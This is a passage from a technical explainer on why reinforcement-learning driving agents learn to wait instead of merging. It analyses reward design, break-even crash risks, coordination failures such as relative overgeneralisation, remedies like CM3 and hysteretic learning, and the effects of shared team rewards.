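For comparison, they estimated how often American drivers have police-reported crashes. As a very rough lower bound on the driving safety society accepts, they took the crash risk of drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied it by 37 to account for drunkenness. Even under the crowded-street reward, the strictest of the nine, driving would be a better choice than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenage drivers. This criticism does not apply to the racing game, since nobody expects road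 safety in it.

In the intersection reward, the penalty for waiting strongly affects the tolerated crash risk. A car loses 0.01 every fifth of a second and has 20 seconds to cross. If waiting carried no penalty and the other two returns stayed the same, the tolerated risk would be 7.3 per cent instead of 16.5. A longer time limit raises the tolerated risk. When the view is blocked, the limit is 60 seconds, so the penalty for waiting is 3 and the tolerated risk is about 35 per cent, if a safe crossing still takes four seconds.

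The crowded-street study shows that the penalty a reward function sets for waiting may differ from the penalty the algorithm learns. Waiting for the full 120 seconds should incur a penalty of 120. But the study's researchers told Knox and colleagues that they discarded any run that reached the time limit, without using it to update the estimates of future reward. Those estimates therefore never included the full penalty for waiting until the end.

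The survey suggests that published driving rewards more often penalise crashes too lightly than make waiting too attractive. This is evidence against the general claim that rewards cause cars to wait. But unlike the parked car in the test, a car that stays in its lane and misses its exit can keep collecting speed rewards, so its W may be close to the return for arriving.

The test's result also depends on its assumptions. For the city reward for speed and distance from other cars, Knox and colleagues assumed that the target speed stayed at 60 kilometres an hour, which gives the parked car a return of −3,711. In the original study, however, the learning agent could lower its own target speed. If it brought the target close to zero and other cars stayed at least 20 metres away, it would avoid nearly all the speed penalty and collect the distance reward for six minutes. Its return would be about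 2,290, four times the return for arriving. This calculation doesn't show that any trained car behaved this way, but a designer should still calculate W for the way of waiting that gives the highest return the car's actions allow.

### The eight sanity checks

The ranking and the tolerated risk are two of eight sanity checks that Knox and colleagues propose. Failing any of the first five means the reward is faulty, and failing any of the last three is a warning.

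| Check | The problem to look for | Result in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a style of driving, not its results, without a guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 used shaping; none of the 8 studied in detail discussed a guarantee |
| 2. Wrong ranking | A worse drive has a higher return than a better one | 7 of 9 failed |
| 3. Wrong risk tolerance | The tolerated crash risk exceeds what people accept | 9 of 9 failed |
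| 4. Learnable loopholes | Unwanted behaviour increases the return | No catastrophic cases; one subtle case in the racing game |
| 5. Missing attributes | The reward leaves out a result that people care about | 10 of 10 failed |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same result | No count given |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until training gives good behaviour | All 8 teams that described their process did this |
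| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits the reward details, discount factor, step length or what ends an episode | 9 of 10 |

Judging which attributes are missing is subjective, as Knox and colleagues acknowledge, because there is no agreed list of everything a driving reward should measure.

The last two checks are especially relevant to waiting. Nobody can calculate W without the discount factor and the rules for ending an episode. A reward tuned by trial and error may prevent waiting under one algorithm but not under another. Knox's lecture describes a later study in which experts designed rewards for a simple game. Of these experts, 83 per cent chose rewards by ranking how desirable each situation was, and they reasoned poorly about how those rewards would add up over time. Someone designing a driving reward this way could easily give a small bonus for a safe position without adding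 up what a car would collect by staying there.

### Speed, lane and lane-change terms

Several teams that trained a single car warn that particular terms can make it stop. In Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, the car drives on a three-lane motorway and chooses an action once a second. Each step's reward subtracts

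- 1 times a term that grows as the car gets close to a vehicle ahead or behind in its lane;
- 0.5 times the square of the difference between actual and desired speed;
- 20 for a collision;
- 0.01 times the square of the change in speed;
- 0.01 for a lane change.

Makantasis and colleagues write that a small weight on speed would make the car creep along or not move at all. Their reward formula makes this plausible. If the desired speed were 20 metres per second, a stationary car would lose 200 in reward each second at their weight of 0.5, ten times the collision penalty. At a weight of 0.005 it would lose 2 each second, so it could stand still for almost ten seconds before losing as much as in one collision. They set the weights by trial and error and give this warning to explain their choice, but they don't report how often a car stopped.

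A penalty for leaving the lane can have the same effect. Gao, Mu and colleagues (2022), in *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving*, trained a car in a simulated town in episodes of 1,000 steps. At each step, the car gained a reward equal to its speed in metres per second and lost a constant 0.1, which was meant to keep it moving. It also lost 200 for a collision and 1 for straying more than 2 metres from its path. They explain that they kept the penalty for straying small because a car with an excessive one tends to learn to wait until the episode ends.

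This could happen with their own numbers. At their discount factor of 0.99, an agent that waits for the whole episode loses about 10 in discounted reward. Suppose an agent that cannot yet steer earns 20 in speed rewards before it leaves the lane and the episode ends. Waiting would be better for it if the penalty for leaving the lane were above about 30, though such a penalty would hardly affect a skilled driver.

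Gao and colleagues' test results suggest that the reward is only part of the explanation. They trained several algorithms with the same reward and tested them on random stretches of road for 500 steps. They counted a run as incomplete if the car avoided collisions and stayed in its lane but finished with a return of 300 or less. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, left 41 per cent of runs incomplete and covered 55.5 metres on average. Their own method left 0.3 per cent incomplete and covered 243.5 metres. The car may have been waiting in some of the incomplete runs, but repeated speeding penalties could also have kept the return low.

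A penalty for changing lanes bears directly on the required manoeuvre. If every lane change costs α, whether or not it succeeds, the break-even risk becomes

(B − W − α) / (B + C)

When α is as large as B − W, the break-even risk is zero, so even a perfectly safe lane change is not worth making.

Many published lane-change penalties are too small to make waiting the best choice. Makantasis and colleagues chose 0.01 so that the car could still overtake. Two of the rewards in the survey by Knox and colleagues have penalties of 0.01 and 0.25, and both give a car up to 1 at every step for driving at a good speed. *Cooperative Lane Changing via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2019) tested penalties from 0 to 48. The rest of its reward consisted of the traffic flow and a term for how far the car fell below its desired speed. The speed term was scaled by the range of permitted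 speeds, so it could subtract at most 1 per step. With the paper's discount factor of 0.9, removing the largest possible speed deficit for ever would be worth at most 10. A penalty of 16 or more therefore exceeds anything the car could gain in speed, although a lane change might still increase the total reward by improving the traffic flow.

Wang and colleagues had a good reason to penalise lane changes, because needless ones can set off stop-and-go waves. In a simulated accident, a penalty of 8 cleared a jam that persisted without one. The penalty that gave the highest average speed was larger in heavier traffic and on roads with fewer lanes. But the cars in their experiments changed lanes only to travel faster, and none had to reach an exit. Where some cars must change lanes, the same penalty for every lane change would also discourage the necessary ones, and it would be largest in dense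 traffic, where those changes are hardest.

### The ethical case for a heavy penalty

A collision penalty can be too large, even though a crash can kill people and a missed exit only delays the driver by a few minutes. Knox and colleagues discuss measuring both outcomes in money, and cite the US Department of Transportation's 2020 figure of $11.6 million for preventing one death. At that value, if missing an exit costs $5, a driver should accept no more than about one chance in 2.3 million of killing someone to reach it.

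By that standard, even Schester and Ortiz's penalties are low. If each merge covers 100 metres, their penalty of 100,000 makes merging worthwhile for a car that crashes about once every 10 kilometres, and their penalty of 1,000,000 makes it worthwhile for one that crashes about once every 100 kilometres. The estimate for drunk teenagers works out at roughly one crash per 2,000 kilometres. With B = 1,000, the penalty would have to be about 20 million to bring the break-even risk down to that level, which is 0.005 per cent per merge. The comparison is rough because merging is riskier than ordinary driving, but the gap is very large.

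A reward designed with explicit concern for ethics does not necessarily include a large collision penalty. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives a car 25 for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. With these terms alone and W = 0, the break-even risk of hitting a pedestrian is 62.5 per cent. Safe reinforcement learning often limits harm through a separate constraint, so the reward need not reflect the full value of safety.

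The objection is right about how to judge a fully trained car. If its crash risk is far below the break-even point, it will still merge, however heavy the crash penalty. But training applies the same penalty to a car that is still learning. If that car crashes in 5 per cent of its attempts and waiting carries no penalty, the crash penalty correctly discourages it from merging at its present level of skill, but doesn't show it that a safer way of merging exists.

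Knox and colleagues consider the argument that heavy penalties can leave a car stuck in this way, but they reject lenient penalties as the answer. They argue that the reward should reflect what people want from the finished car and should not change with the car's skill. They suggest two alternatives, neither of which they tested: starting from a policy that can already drive reasonably well, or starting with a small collision penalty and gradually raising it to its true value.

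Designers can also keep the penalty and stop treating waiting as free. Missing the manoeuvre has a real cost, which the reward can include, and rewards for progress are one way of doing so. Stopping on a live road is dangerous too. If a waiting car has a probability q of being hit, and waiting otherwise costs nothing, attempting the merge pays when

p < (B + qC) / (B + C)

With B = 1,000, C = 100,000 and q = 0.5 per cent, the break-even risk rises from 0.99 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. In realistic traffic, a heavy collision penalty therefore discourages waiting as well as merging. But if all the surrounding cars have also learned to brake, q falls towards zero and waiting becomes almost risk-free again.

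## How training settles on slowing down when the manoeuvre would pay more

Cars can learn to wait even when the reward for completing a manoeuvre is well above the reward for waiting. The break-even calculation holds the other cars' behaviour fixed, but early in joint training those cars act almost at random. A car may therefore avoid changing lanes because its neighbour has not yet learned to make room.

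### A game with two stable outcomes

A small invented game isolates the problem. Car one needs to change lanes, and it can either change or slow down. Car two is level with it in the target lane and can either make room or hold its speed. They choose at the same moment and both receive the same payoff:

| | Car two makes room | Car two holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Car one changes lane** | 10 | −30 |
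| **Car one slows** | 1 | 2 |

The −30 stands for a collision. If car one slows, the payoff is slightly higher when car two holds its speed, because making room would delay car two with no benefit.

Changing lane and making room form a Nash equilibrium. If only car one switched to slowing, the payoff would fall from 10 to 1, and if only car two switched to holding its speed, it would fall to −30. Slowing and holding speed also form a Nash equilibrium. If only car one switched to changing lane, the payoff would fall from 2 to −30, and if only car two switched to making room, it would fall to 1. This second equilibrium is a simple example of degenerate cooperation, because the cars avoid a crash but don't complete the lane change, even though they could do so safely for five times the payoff.

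One program controlling both cars would compare the four payoffs and choose the 10. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states more generally that if agents share a payoff and the full state is visible, finding the best joint policy is a single-agent problem. This does not guarantee that agents choosing separately will arrive at that policy.

Let q be the probability that car two makes room. Car one's average payoffs are

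changing: 10q − 30(1 − q) = 40q − 30

slowing: q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q

If car two makes room half the time, changing lanes earns an average reward of −10 and slowing down earns 1.5. Changing lanes is better only when q, the probability that car two makes room, is above 32/41, or about 78 per cent.

Now let p be the probability that car one changes lane. Car two's average payoffs are

making room: 10p + (1 − p) = 1 + 9p

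holding speed: −30p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 32p

Car two does better by making room when p, the probability that car one changes lane, is above 1/41.

### Which car learns first

Suppose car two learns first, while car one still chooses at random. Car two's average reward is 5.5 for making room and −14 for holding speed, so it learns to make room. Car one then receives 10 for changing lanes and 1 for slowing down, so it learns to change lanes, and the cars reach the better equilibrium.

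If car one learns first, while car two makes room only half the time, it learns to slow down. Once car one changes lane less than once in 41 tries, car two does better by holding its speed. From then on, neither car can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

Usually both cars learn at once, and the outcome depends partly on how long they keep trying random actions. Under ε-greedy exploration, a common scheme, an agent acts at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently rates highest. A car that prefers slowing therefore still changes lane in a fraction ε/2 of its tries. While ε is above 4.9 per cent, these random lane changes are frequent enough to make car two prefer making room. Car two then makes room in a fraction 1 − ε/2 of its tries, which exceeds 78 per cent once ε is below 44 per cent. Cars with accurate estimates would therefore leave the standoff while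 ε is between 4.9 and 44 per cent, but the standoff is stable once ε falls below 4.9 per cent.

Estimates take time to become accurate, however. Suppose car one has learned to value changing lanes at −10, ε is 20 per cent, and car two has begun to make room, so that the payoff from changing now averages 6. If car one moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new payoff, it needs about 12 more lane changes to prefer changing, or about 120 tries. If it instead averages all its past payoffs, and has already made 1,000 lane changes worth −10 on average, it needs about 2,300 more, or 23,000 tries, and exploration may have faded by then.

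A heavier collision penalty gives car two more reason to make room but car one less reason to change lane. If the penalty is −1,000 instead of −30, car two should make room even if car one changes lane only once in 1,011 tries. But car one should change lane only if car two makes room more than 99.1 per cent of the time, so ε has to fall below 1.8 per cent. At that level, car one changes lane by accident less than once in 110 tries, so it has little chance to discover that car two now makes room.

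### The penalty games of Claus and Boutilier

The classic study of this trap is by Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. Their agents used a simple form of Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate Q(a) of the payoff from each action a. After receiving a payoff r, it makes the adjustment

Q(a) ← Q(a) + λ(r − Q(a))

where λ, the learning rate, sets how far the estimate moves. In their penalty game, two agents, A and B, share these payoffs, with k zero or negative:

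| | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b₀** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **b₁** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **b₂** | k | 0 | 10 |

The agents can earn 10 in two ways, but they receive the penalty k if they aim for different ones. The middle actions earn 2 when chosen together, and neither ever earns less than 0. When k is −100 and B acts at random, a₀ and a₂ each average −30, while a₁ averages 0.67. Both agents therefore stop choosing their outer actions and almost certainly settle on the middle ones, for a payoff of 2. Claus and Boutilier ran 100 trials at each of several penalties and found that the agents reached a payoff of 10 more often as k approached zero.

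Knowing more about the partner hardly helped. Claus and Boutilier compared independent learners, which record only their own actions and payoffs, with joint-action learners, which estimate a value for every combination of actions and count how often the partner chooses each one. A joint-action learner stuck at a payoff of 2 has learned that some combinations yield 10. But it rates each action by its average payoff, given how often the partner has chosen each of its own actions, so it keeps making the same choice. A car that observes and predicts its neighbours could get stuck in the same way.

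Their climbing game shows that agents can keep improving and still miss the best outcome:

| | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b₀** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **b₁** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **b₂** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The agents almost always start with a₂ and b₂, which earn 5. B then discovers that b₁ earns 6 against a₂. A responds with a₁, which raises the payoff to 7, and they stay there. To reach 11 they would have to switch together, because the payoff is −30 if only one of them makes that switch. A reward curve that climbs steadily and then levels off is therefore not evidence that a group of cars has found the best joint behaviour.

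### Relative overgeneralisation

The usual name for this failure, relative overgeneralisation, comes from research on evolutionary algorithms. *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Wiegand, 2003) examines a method that breaks a problem into parts and evolves a separate population of candidate solutions for each part. A candidate's score depends on how well it works with candidates from the other populations. Wiegand defines relative overgeneralisation as the attraction of populations towards areas where many strategies perform well relative to their partners.

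Such an area may be far from the best solution. A broad region of moderately good combinations can draw the populations away from a narrow region containing the best one. *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* attributes this largely to averaging each candidate's results over all partners, good and bad, which favours "jacks-of-all-trades" over candidates that excel with a particular partner.

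In the two-car game, slowing down earns 1 or 2 whatever car two does, while changing lane earns 10 if car two takes the right action and −30 if it takes the wrong one. Real merges plausibly have the same structure, because a car can brake safely in many ways, but a merge in dense traffic works only if the two cars' speeds and timing match.

Wiegand argues that these algorithms can settle on inferior solutions even with perfect information, infinite populations and no random noise. The −10 in the two-car game is also free of random noise, because it is the exact average payoff of changing lane against a partner that makes room half the time. More data about that partner would not change it.

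Reinforcement-learning researchers have adopted the term. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested the effect in a small grid world where two agents get the highest reward by meeting at one position but lose 10 if one of them strays. Meeting at another position is safer but gives a smaller reward. Agents that maximised their average return tended to concentrate on the safer position, even though the values were calculated exactly instead of estimated from samples. An update that gave more weight to good outcomes helped the agents reach the position with the higher reward.

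### Fading exploration and changing partners

Claus and Boutilier argue that their learners will almost surely reach some equilibrium if the learning rate falls suitably, every action remains possible and exploration fades. That equilibrium need not be the best one, and fading exploration makes it harder to leave. In the two-car game with ε at 10 per cent, both cars leave the standoff together in one try in 400. Car one changes lane alone 19 times as often, and crashes each time. With ε at 1 per cent, the cars leave the standoff together only once in 40,000 tries, and there are 199 crashes for every success.

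Many algorithms store past experience in a replay buffer and train a neural network on small random batches from it. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each joint action then affects training in proportion to how often the agents choose it. If the best joint action is rare, the network mostly learns to predict the payoffs of worse ones. In some methods that build a team's value from separate values for each agent, this makes an agent underestimate its own best action. If one try in 400 produces a successful lane change, it would appear about once in every three batches of 128 samples.

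The buffer may also hold collisions with a partner that has since learned to make room. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat list five obstacles to coordination between independent learners, including partners' changing behaviour and partners' exploration. Chalaki and Malikopoulos (2020), in *A Hysteretic Q-learning Coordination Framework for Emerging Mobility Systems in Smart Cities*, describe the consequence at an intersection, where a car may choose the best action and still receive a penalty because another car chose badly.

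These reasons may partly explain why Schester and Ortiz's ramp cars stayed in their local minimum of constant braking, but nobody has tested this. In self-play, the partner changes with every update.

### CM3: learn to drive alone, then together

Yang, Nakhaei and colleagues (2018) apply a similar diagnosis in *CM3* to agents with individual goals, such as cars with different target lanes. They describe two ways random exploration fails. Agents that cannot make progress towards their own goals rarely reach the situations where they need to cooperate. In situations that demand precise coordination, exploratory actions easily bring penalties, so the agents may learn to avoid the coordination problem and miss their goals.

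Their remedy is to train the agents in two stages. In the first, a single car learns to reach any lane on an empty road. It has two networks, an actor that serves as its policy and a critic that estimates future reward. Because there are no other cars, both networks can be small and take no input about traffic.

The second stage puts several cars on the road. Each car starts with the trained weights and gains a network module for observing the others. This module connects to a hidden layer of the original network. The critic gains a similar module, and all the cars then continue learning together.

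Yang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two agents that must swap ends of a grid four squares long and three wide. If each agent follows its single-agent policy half the time and acts at random otherwise, they calculate a 1 per cent chance that both will step aside and pass each other. If both always act at random, the chance is about 0.003 per cent. Both figures appear too high because the formula omits the one-in-four chance of choosing the required sidestep, but correcting this doesn't change their ratio, which is about 380.

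In the two-car game, the first stage would give car one a strong habit of changing lane. Car two would then gain by making room, since car one would be changing lane far more often than once in 41 tries. The curriculum changes where joint training starts, but both equilibria remain, so the cars could still end in the standoff. Car one would crash until car two learned to make room, and it might learn to slow down before then.

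### The credit function

The second part of CM3 is a way of working out how one car's action affects another car's goal, which is a form of credit assignment. The credit function is

Qₙ(s, aₘ) = the expected discounted return of car n if car m takes action aₘ in state s

with all the other cars, and car m itself from the next step on, following their current policies. Training uses it to calculate an advantage for every pair of cars:

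Aₙ,ₘ = Qₙ(s, a₁, …, a_N) − Σ π(a′ₘ) Qₙ(s, a′ₘ)

The first term is car n's expected return after the actions all N cars took. The second is the average of the credit function over the actions car m might have taken, weighted by their probabilities under its policy π. Training makes car m's chosen action more likely when the sum of these advantages over all the cars' goals is positive. A car can therefore learn to make room even if its own reward depends only on its own lane.

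If car one changes lane half the time, the credit function for car one's goal assigns 5.5 to car two making room and −14 to it holding speed. But if car two makes room only half the time, the same function assigns −10 to car one changing lane. The function averages over the partner's current behaviour, so it does not remove relative overgeneralisation.

The weighted average in the advantage equals car n's expected return before anyone acts, whichever car m the calculation uses, so with exact values the credit function makes no difference to the advantage. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the equality and rely on experiments to show that learning the function makes training more stable.

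### The lane-change experiments

Yang and colleagues tested CM3 in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, on a straight four-lane road 200 metres long. Two cars entered at about 30 metres per second, close together, and each had a target lane. Every fifth of a second, a car could accelerate, brake, keep its speed and lane, or move a quarter of a lane to the left or right. It could see 15 metres ahead and behind. Its reward consisted of

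- up to 10 on reaching the end of the road, reduced in proportion to its distance from the centre of the target lane;
- −1 for a collision;
- −10 for taking more than 33 steps, or 6.6 seconds;
- −0.1 for driving faster than 35.7 metres per second.

The time limit allowed almost no slowing down. Covering the 190 metres to the finish takes 6.3 seconds at 30 metres per second, so a car that braked noticeably would run out of time and lose ten times as much reward as in a collision. The easy way to avoid the manoeuvre was instead to drive straight on.

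Yang and colleagues report that two of the comparison methods, IAC and COMA, became stuck in local optima where the cars drove straight and did not merge. IAC trains each car independently on its own reward, while COMA trains the cars on their total reward and compares each action with the alternatives that car had. CM3 and QMIX, a method that combines the cars' separate value estimates into a team value, both found cooperative solutions, with no clear difference between them.

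CM3, IAC and COMA were trained on an empty road and then tested in heavy simulated traffic. The scores below are the two cars' combined rewards, averaged over 100 episodes, out of a maximum of 20. The last column gives the calculated score for driving straight on without a collision, assuming the reward measures distance from the target as a fraction of the road's width.

| Starting lanes | Target lanes | CM3 | IAC | COMA | Driving straight |
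|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 3, 0 | 16.17 | 11.40 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Random | Random | 14.93 | 12.20 | 12.93 | 13.75 |
| 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 15.85 | 14.32 | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| 0, 1 | 3, 2 | 16.35 | 9.73 | 8.1 | 10.00 |

COMA's scores of exactly 10.00 and 15.00 are what two cars would earn by never changing lane and never colliding. CM3 scored higher in the same traffic, which indicates that better joint policies were available, at least in the first configuration, where the gap is large. This makes COMA's cars one of the clearest recorded cases of degenerate cooperation, although they kept their speed instead of braking. The evidence from CM3 is weaker where the cars only had to swap adjacent lanes, because it scored just 0.85 more there than cars driving straight would.

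A successful lane change earned more than driving straight, adding 2.5 to the 7.5 that a car received one lane from its target. Even if a collision lost the car its whole arrival reward, changing lanes would still be the better choice at any collision risk below about 23 per cent. In the first stage of CM3, which took 2,500 episodes, a single car learned to reach its target lane, so the basic driving task was learnable with this reward.

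Penalties from early exploration are a less certain cause of the failure. Yang and colleagues attribute the SUMO result mainly to credit assignment, because the cars started in a situation that already required cooperation. Exploration schedules may also have mattered. All the methods trained for 50,000 episodes with two cars, and each reduced exploration from 50 to 5 per cent. This took 1,000 episodes for IAC, 10,000 for COMA and 40,000 for QMIX, the comparison method that succeeded. CM3 also succeeded, with a 1,000-episode schedule, but its cars could already change lanes.

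Yang and colleagues tested the design with two ablations, versions of the system with one part removed. Without the first stage of training, the cars learned more slowly and less stably. Without the credit function, they quickly learned to reach their own goals but collided often and could not maintain a cooperative solution. These results support using both parts, though in SUMO exploration also fell over 40,000 episodes in both ablations, instead of 1,000 in the full system. Yang and colleagues ran each method three times and reported learning curves for the ablations, but no collision or completion rates.

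In a simpler task, where circular agents moved to assigned targets on an open plane, the independent learners eventually matched CM3 but needed over 15,000 more episodes. Yang and colleagues attribute their catching up to the reward, which depended at every step on each agent's distance from its target.

### Optimistic learning on the road

Another remedy is to give less weight to bad outcomes that a partner may have caused. Claus and Boutilier tried this with joint-action learners in the penalty game with k = −10. Rating each action by its best possible payoff worked badly because the agents could not agree on which of the two outcomes worth 10 to aim for. When they also considered how likely the partner was to choose the matching action, they reached one of those outcomes every time.

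Hysteretic Q-learning is a version for independent learners. It uses a learning rate α when an outcome is better than expected and a smaller rate β when it is worse. In the two-car game with a partner that makes room half the time, the estimate for changing lane settles around

(10α − 30β) / (α + β)

The estimate for changing lane exceeds the estimate for slowing if β is less than about a quarter of α. With β at a tenth of α, changing lane scores 6.4 and slowing scores 1.9, so car one keeps changing lane long enough for car two to learn to make room.

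The method is risky because it cannot distinguish a partner that is still learning from one whose behaviour is fixed. If car two were a human driver who always made room half the time, the true value of changing lane would still be −10, but the car's estimate would stay at 6.4. This optimism suits training in which all the cars are learning, but it would need correcting before the car met other traffic.

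Chalaki and Malikopoulos tested hysteretic Q-learning on four cars approaching an intersection without traffic lights, one from each direction. None of them turned or changed lane. Each car received a penalty of 100 for a collision or for following too closely, a penalty for delay, and a reward of 40 on leaving if no car had crashed. After two million training episodes, they ran 1,000 test simulations. They show the cars' paths for one of these, in which all four cars crossed in the order they had arrived.

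A further test had eight cars, but a first-come, first-served rule set each car's crossing time, so the cars did not have to learn who should go first. In both tests, Chalaki and Malikopoulos compared their method with a conventional controller, not with ordinary Q-learning, and they give no collision or completion rates. The study shows that optimistic learners can learn to cross, but it does not show that their optimism prevented a standoff.

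Evidence from outside driving is mixed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Bi-level Actor-Critic for Multi-agent Coordination*, tested several algorithms 100 times each on a matrix game with equilibria worth 15 and 30. Hysteretic learning never reached the equilibrium worth 30, and neither did lenient learning, a related method that tends to ignore low payoffs early in training. Ordinary independent learning reached it in 37 per cent of runs. This is surprising, because the action leading to that equilibrium has the highest average payoff against a random partner, so the two optimistic methods should have favoured it even more. The way these versions were built or tuned may explain the result.

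Zhang and colleagues' method, Bi-AC, reached the reward of 30 in 90 per cent of runs. During training, it makes one agent the leader and teaches the other to give the best response to the leader's action. If car one were the leader in the two-car game, car two's best response to a lane change would be to make room, for a reward of 10, and its best response to slowing would be to hold speed, for a reward of 2. Car one would therefore change lane. The outcome would be the same if car two were the leader.

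They also tried Bi-AC on a motorway merge with two cars, where the rewards were 50 for going first, 10 for going second and −10 for a collision. Under Bi-AC, the main-road car was the leader and went first in 72.2 per cent of runs, compared with 58.2 per cent under ordinary independent learning. But the cars collided in 2.6 per cent of runs with Bi-AC and only 0.5 per cent with independent learning. The test also could not detect a failure to merge, because the simulator automatically moved the ramp car across if it reached the end of its lane.

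*Inducing Stackelberg Equilibrium through Spatio-Temporal Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) extends the leader-and-follower idea to any number of agents by ranking them in order of priority. After training, an agent uses the shared policy to calculate what the agents ranked above it will do, then chooses its own action. A car could not calculate a human driver's actions this way, because it does not have the driver's policy.

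## What a shared team reward adds to the problem

The two cars in the lane-change game received the same payoff, which did no harm because both took part in the same manoeuvre. In heavier traffic, a shared reward also includes the results of cars not involved in the merge. Teng and colleagues add up the cars' rewards, while some designers average them, but for a fixed number of cars the two methods differ only in scale.

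### What changes when every car receives the same reward

Suppose ten cars each receive the group's average reward. Car one's individual reward is 10 if it merges and 0 if it stays on the ramp. The other nine cars' individual rewards average 5, whatever car one does. If car one merges, every car receives (10 + 45)/10 = 5.5. If it stays on the ramp, every car, including car one, still receives 4.5. Merging remains the better choice, but sharing the reward reduces its advantage from 10 to 1.

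The smaller advantage is harder to learn from. A simple policy-gradient algorithm adjusts the probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed it. If car one waits during an episode in which the others do well, the update makes waiting more likely. Over many episodes these accidental increases cancel out, because the others do just as well when car one merges, but over a few episodes they may not. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) warn in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that the updates become very noisy when the other agents are exploring, especially when there are many of them.

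A team reward can also arrive too late. *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion* (2021) considers rewarding cars for the number of vehicles that leave the road network. A car's actions affect that number only after the car has left, so it never receives the resulting reward.

A shared reward also lowers the break-even crash risk, below which a car should merge, because it includes the other cars' losses. Dividing both the merge reward and the crash penalty by ten does not by itself change the break-even risk. If the merge reward is 10, the crash penalty is 100 per car and waiting is worth nothing, a car that counts only its own reward should merge when its crash risk is below 10/110, or 9.1 per cent. Adding the penalty of the car it hits lowers this to 10/210, or 4.8 per cent. If the crash also ends the episode before the other nine cars earn a combined 45, the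 break-even risk falls to 10/255, or 3.9 per cent.

A team reward has the opposite effect on the car in the target lane. If making room lowers that car's reward by 1 and only its own reward counts, it has no reason to make room except to avoid a crash. Under a team reward, the completed merge adds 10 to the total, so making room produces a net gain of 9. More generally, Foerster and colleagues note that individual rewards often fail to encourage agents to make sacrifices for the group.

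### How the signal from one merge shrinks

Let N be the number of cars, B the reward for a merge and σ the standard deviation of each other car's return. If the other cars' returns are independent of one another and the reward is the average, then

signal = B / N

noise = σ√(N − 1) / N

signal ÷ noise = B / (σ√(N − 1))

In this example, B = 10 and each of the other cars earns 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, so σ = 5. The last column below shows how many episodes of each kind, with a merge and without, are needed for the difference between their average rewards to reach twice its standard error.

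| Cars | Signal | Noise | Signal ÷ noise | Episodes of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 8 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 18 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.29 | 98 |

Heavy collision penalties make the noise much worse, which slows learning even for a car that never crashes. If each of the other cars has a 5 per cent chance of losing 100 and otherwise earns nothing, σ is about 22, and a group of ten needs 342 episodes of each kind instead of 18. A car that tries to merge only once in 40 episodes would take nearly 14,000 episodes to collect that many merges.

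The number of episodes grows in proportion to N − 1. Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, prove that roughly linear growth is unavoidable in the worst case. In their example, each of n agents has two actions, one earning 1 and the other 0, and the learner sees only the average. That average can take n + 1 values, so m trials can produce at most (n + 1)ᵐ different sequences of results. Unless m is large, this is too few to identify a nearly correct choice for every agent. The learner needs at least

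(0.32n − 1.39) / ln(n + 1)

trials. For 100,000 agents this comes to about 2,800, but for ten it is less than one, so the theorem places no real limit on the small groups in most driving experiments.

Bagnell and Ng show that if the learner is given each agent's own reward, the number of trials need grow only with the logarithm of n, the number of agents. This result assumes that each agent directly affects only a limited number of neighbours and that exploration covers every local situation. They also note that a simple algorithm trained only on local rewards may not find the best joint behaviour.

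### The lazy agent

The term "lazy agent" comes from *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017), where it means an agent that stops trying because a teammate has already learned something useful. The lazy agent's exploration would get in the teammate's way and lower the team reward, so training discourages it. In the paper's example, a two-player football team is rewarded for goals, and the weaker player learns not to shoot if its shots usually turn out worse.

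This mechanism is more specific than free-riding on a shared reward, and it applies readily to a merge. A ramp car that is still learning may force main-road traffic to brake or cause a collision, so the team does better in the short term if the car stays on the ramp.

Sunehag and colleagues observed the problem when they trained pairs of agents in small grid worlds. One program controlling both agents learned inefficient policies in which only one was active. Their remedy, value decomposition, approximates the value of a joint action by a sum:

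Q(all observations, all actions) ≈ Q₁(o₁, a₁) + Q₂(o₂, a₂)

The symbol o stands for everything an agent has observed so far. Training adjusts both terms so that their sum predicts the team's return. Each term uses only one agent's observations, so it cannot easily account for rewards that the other agent earned out of sight. In a task where agents fetched objects and returned them, each agent's term learned to rise before that agent's own deliveries, even though the training reward did not show which agent had made them.

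Across seven tasks with ten training runs each, value decomposition did much better than a central controller or independent learners. But when the fetching agents had to use a single corridor, one could still become lazy unless both used the same network weights. With shared weights and a label identifying each agent's role, the agents learned the task perfectly.

Many driving systems already use one set of weights for all cars, which makes it unlikely that one particular car will stay idle permanently. The shared policy could still learn that any car on the ramp should wait, because each car's observations show where it is.

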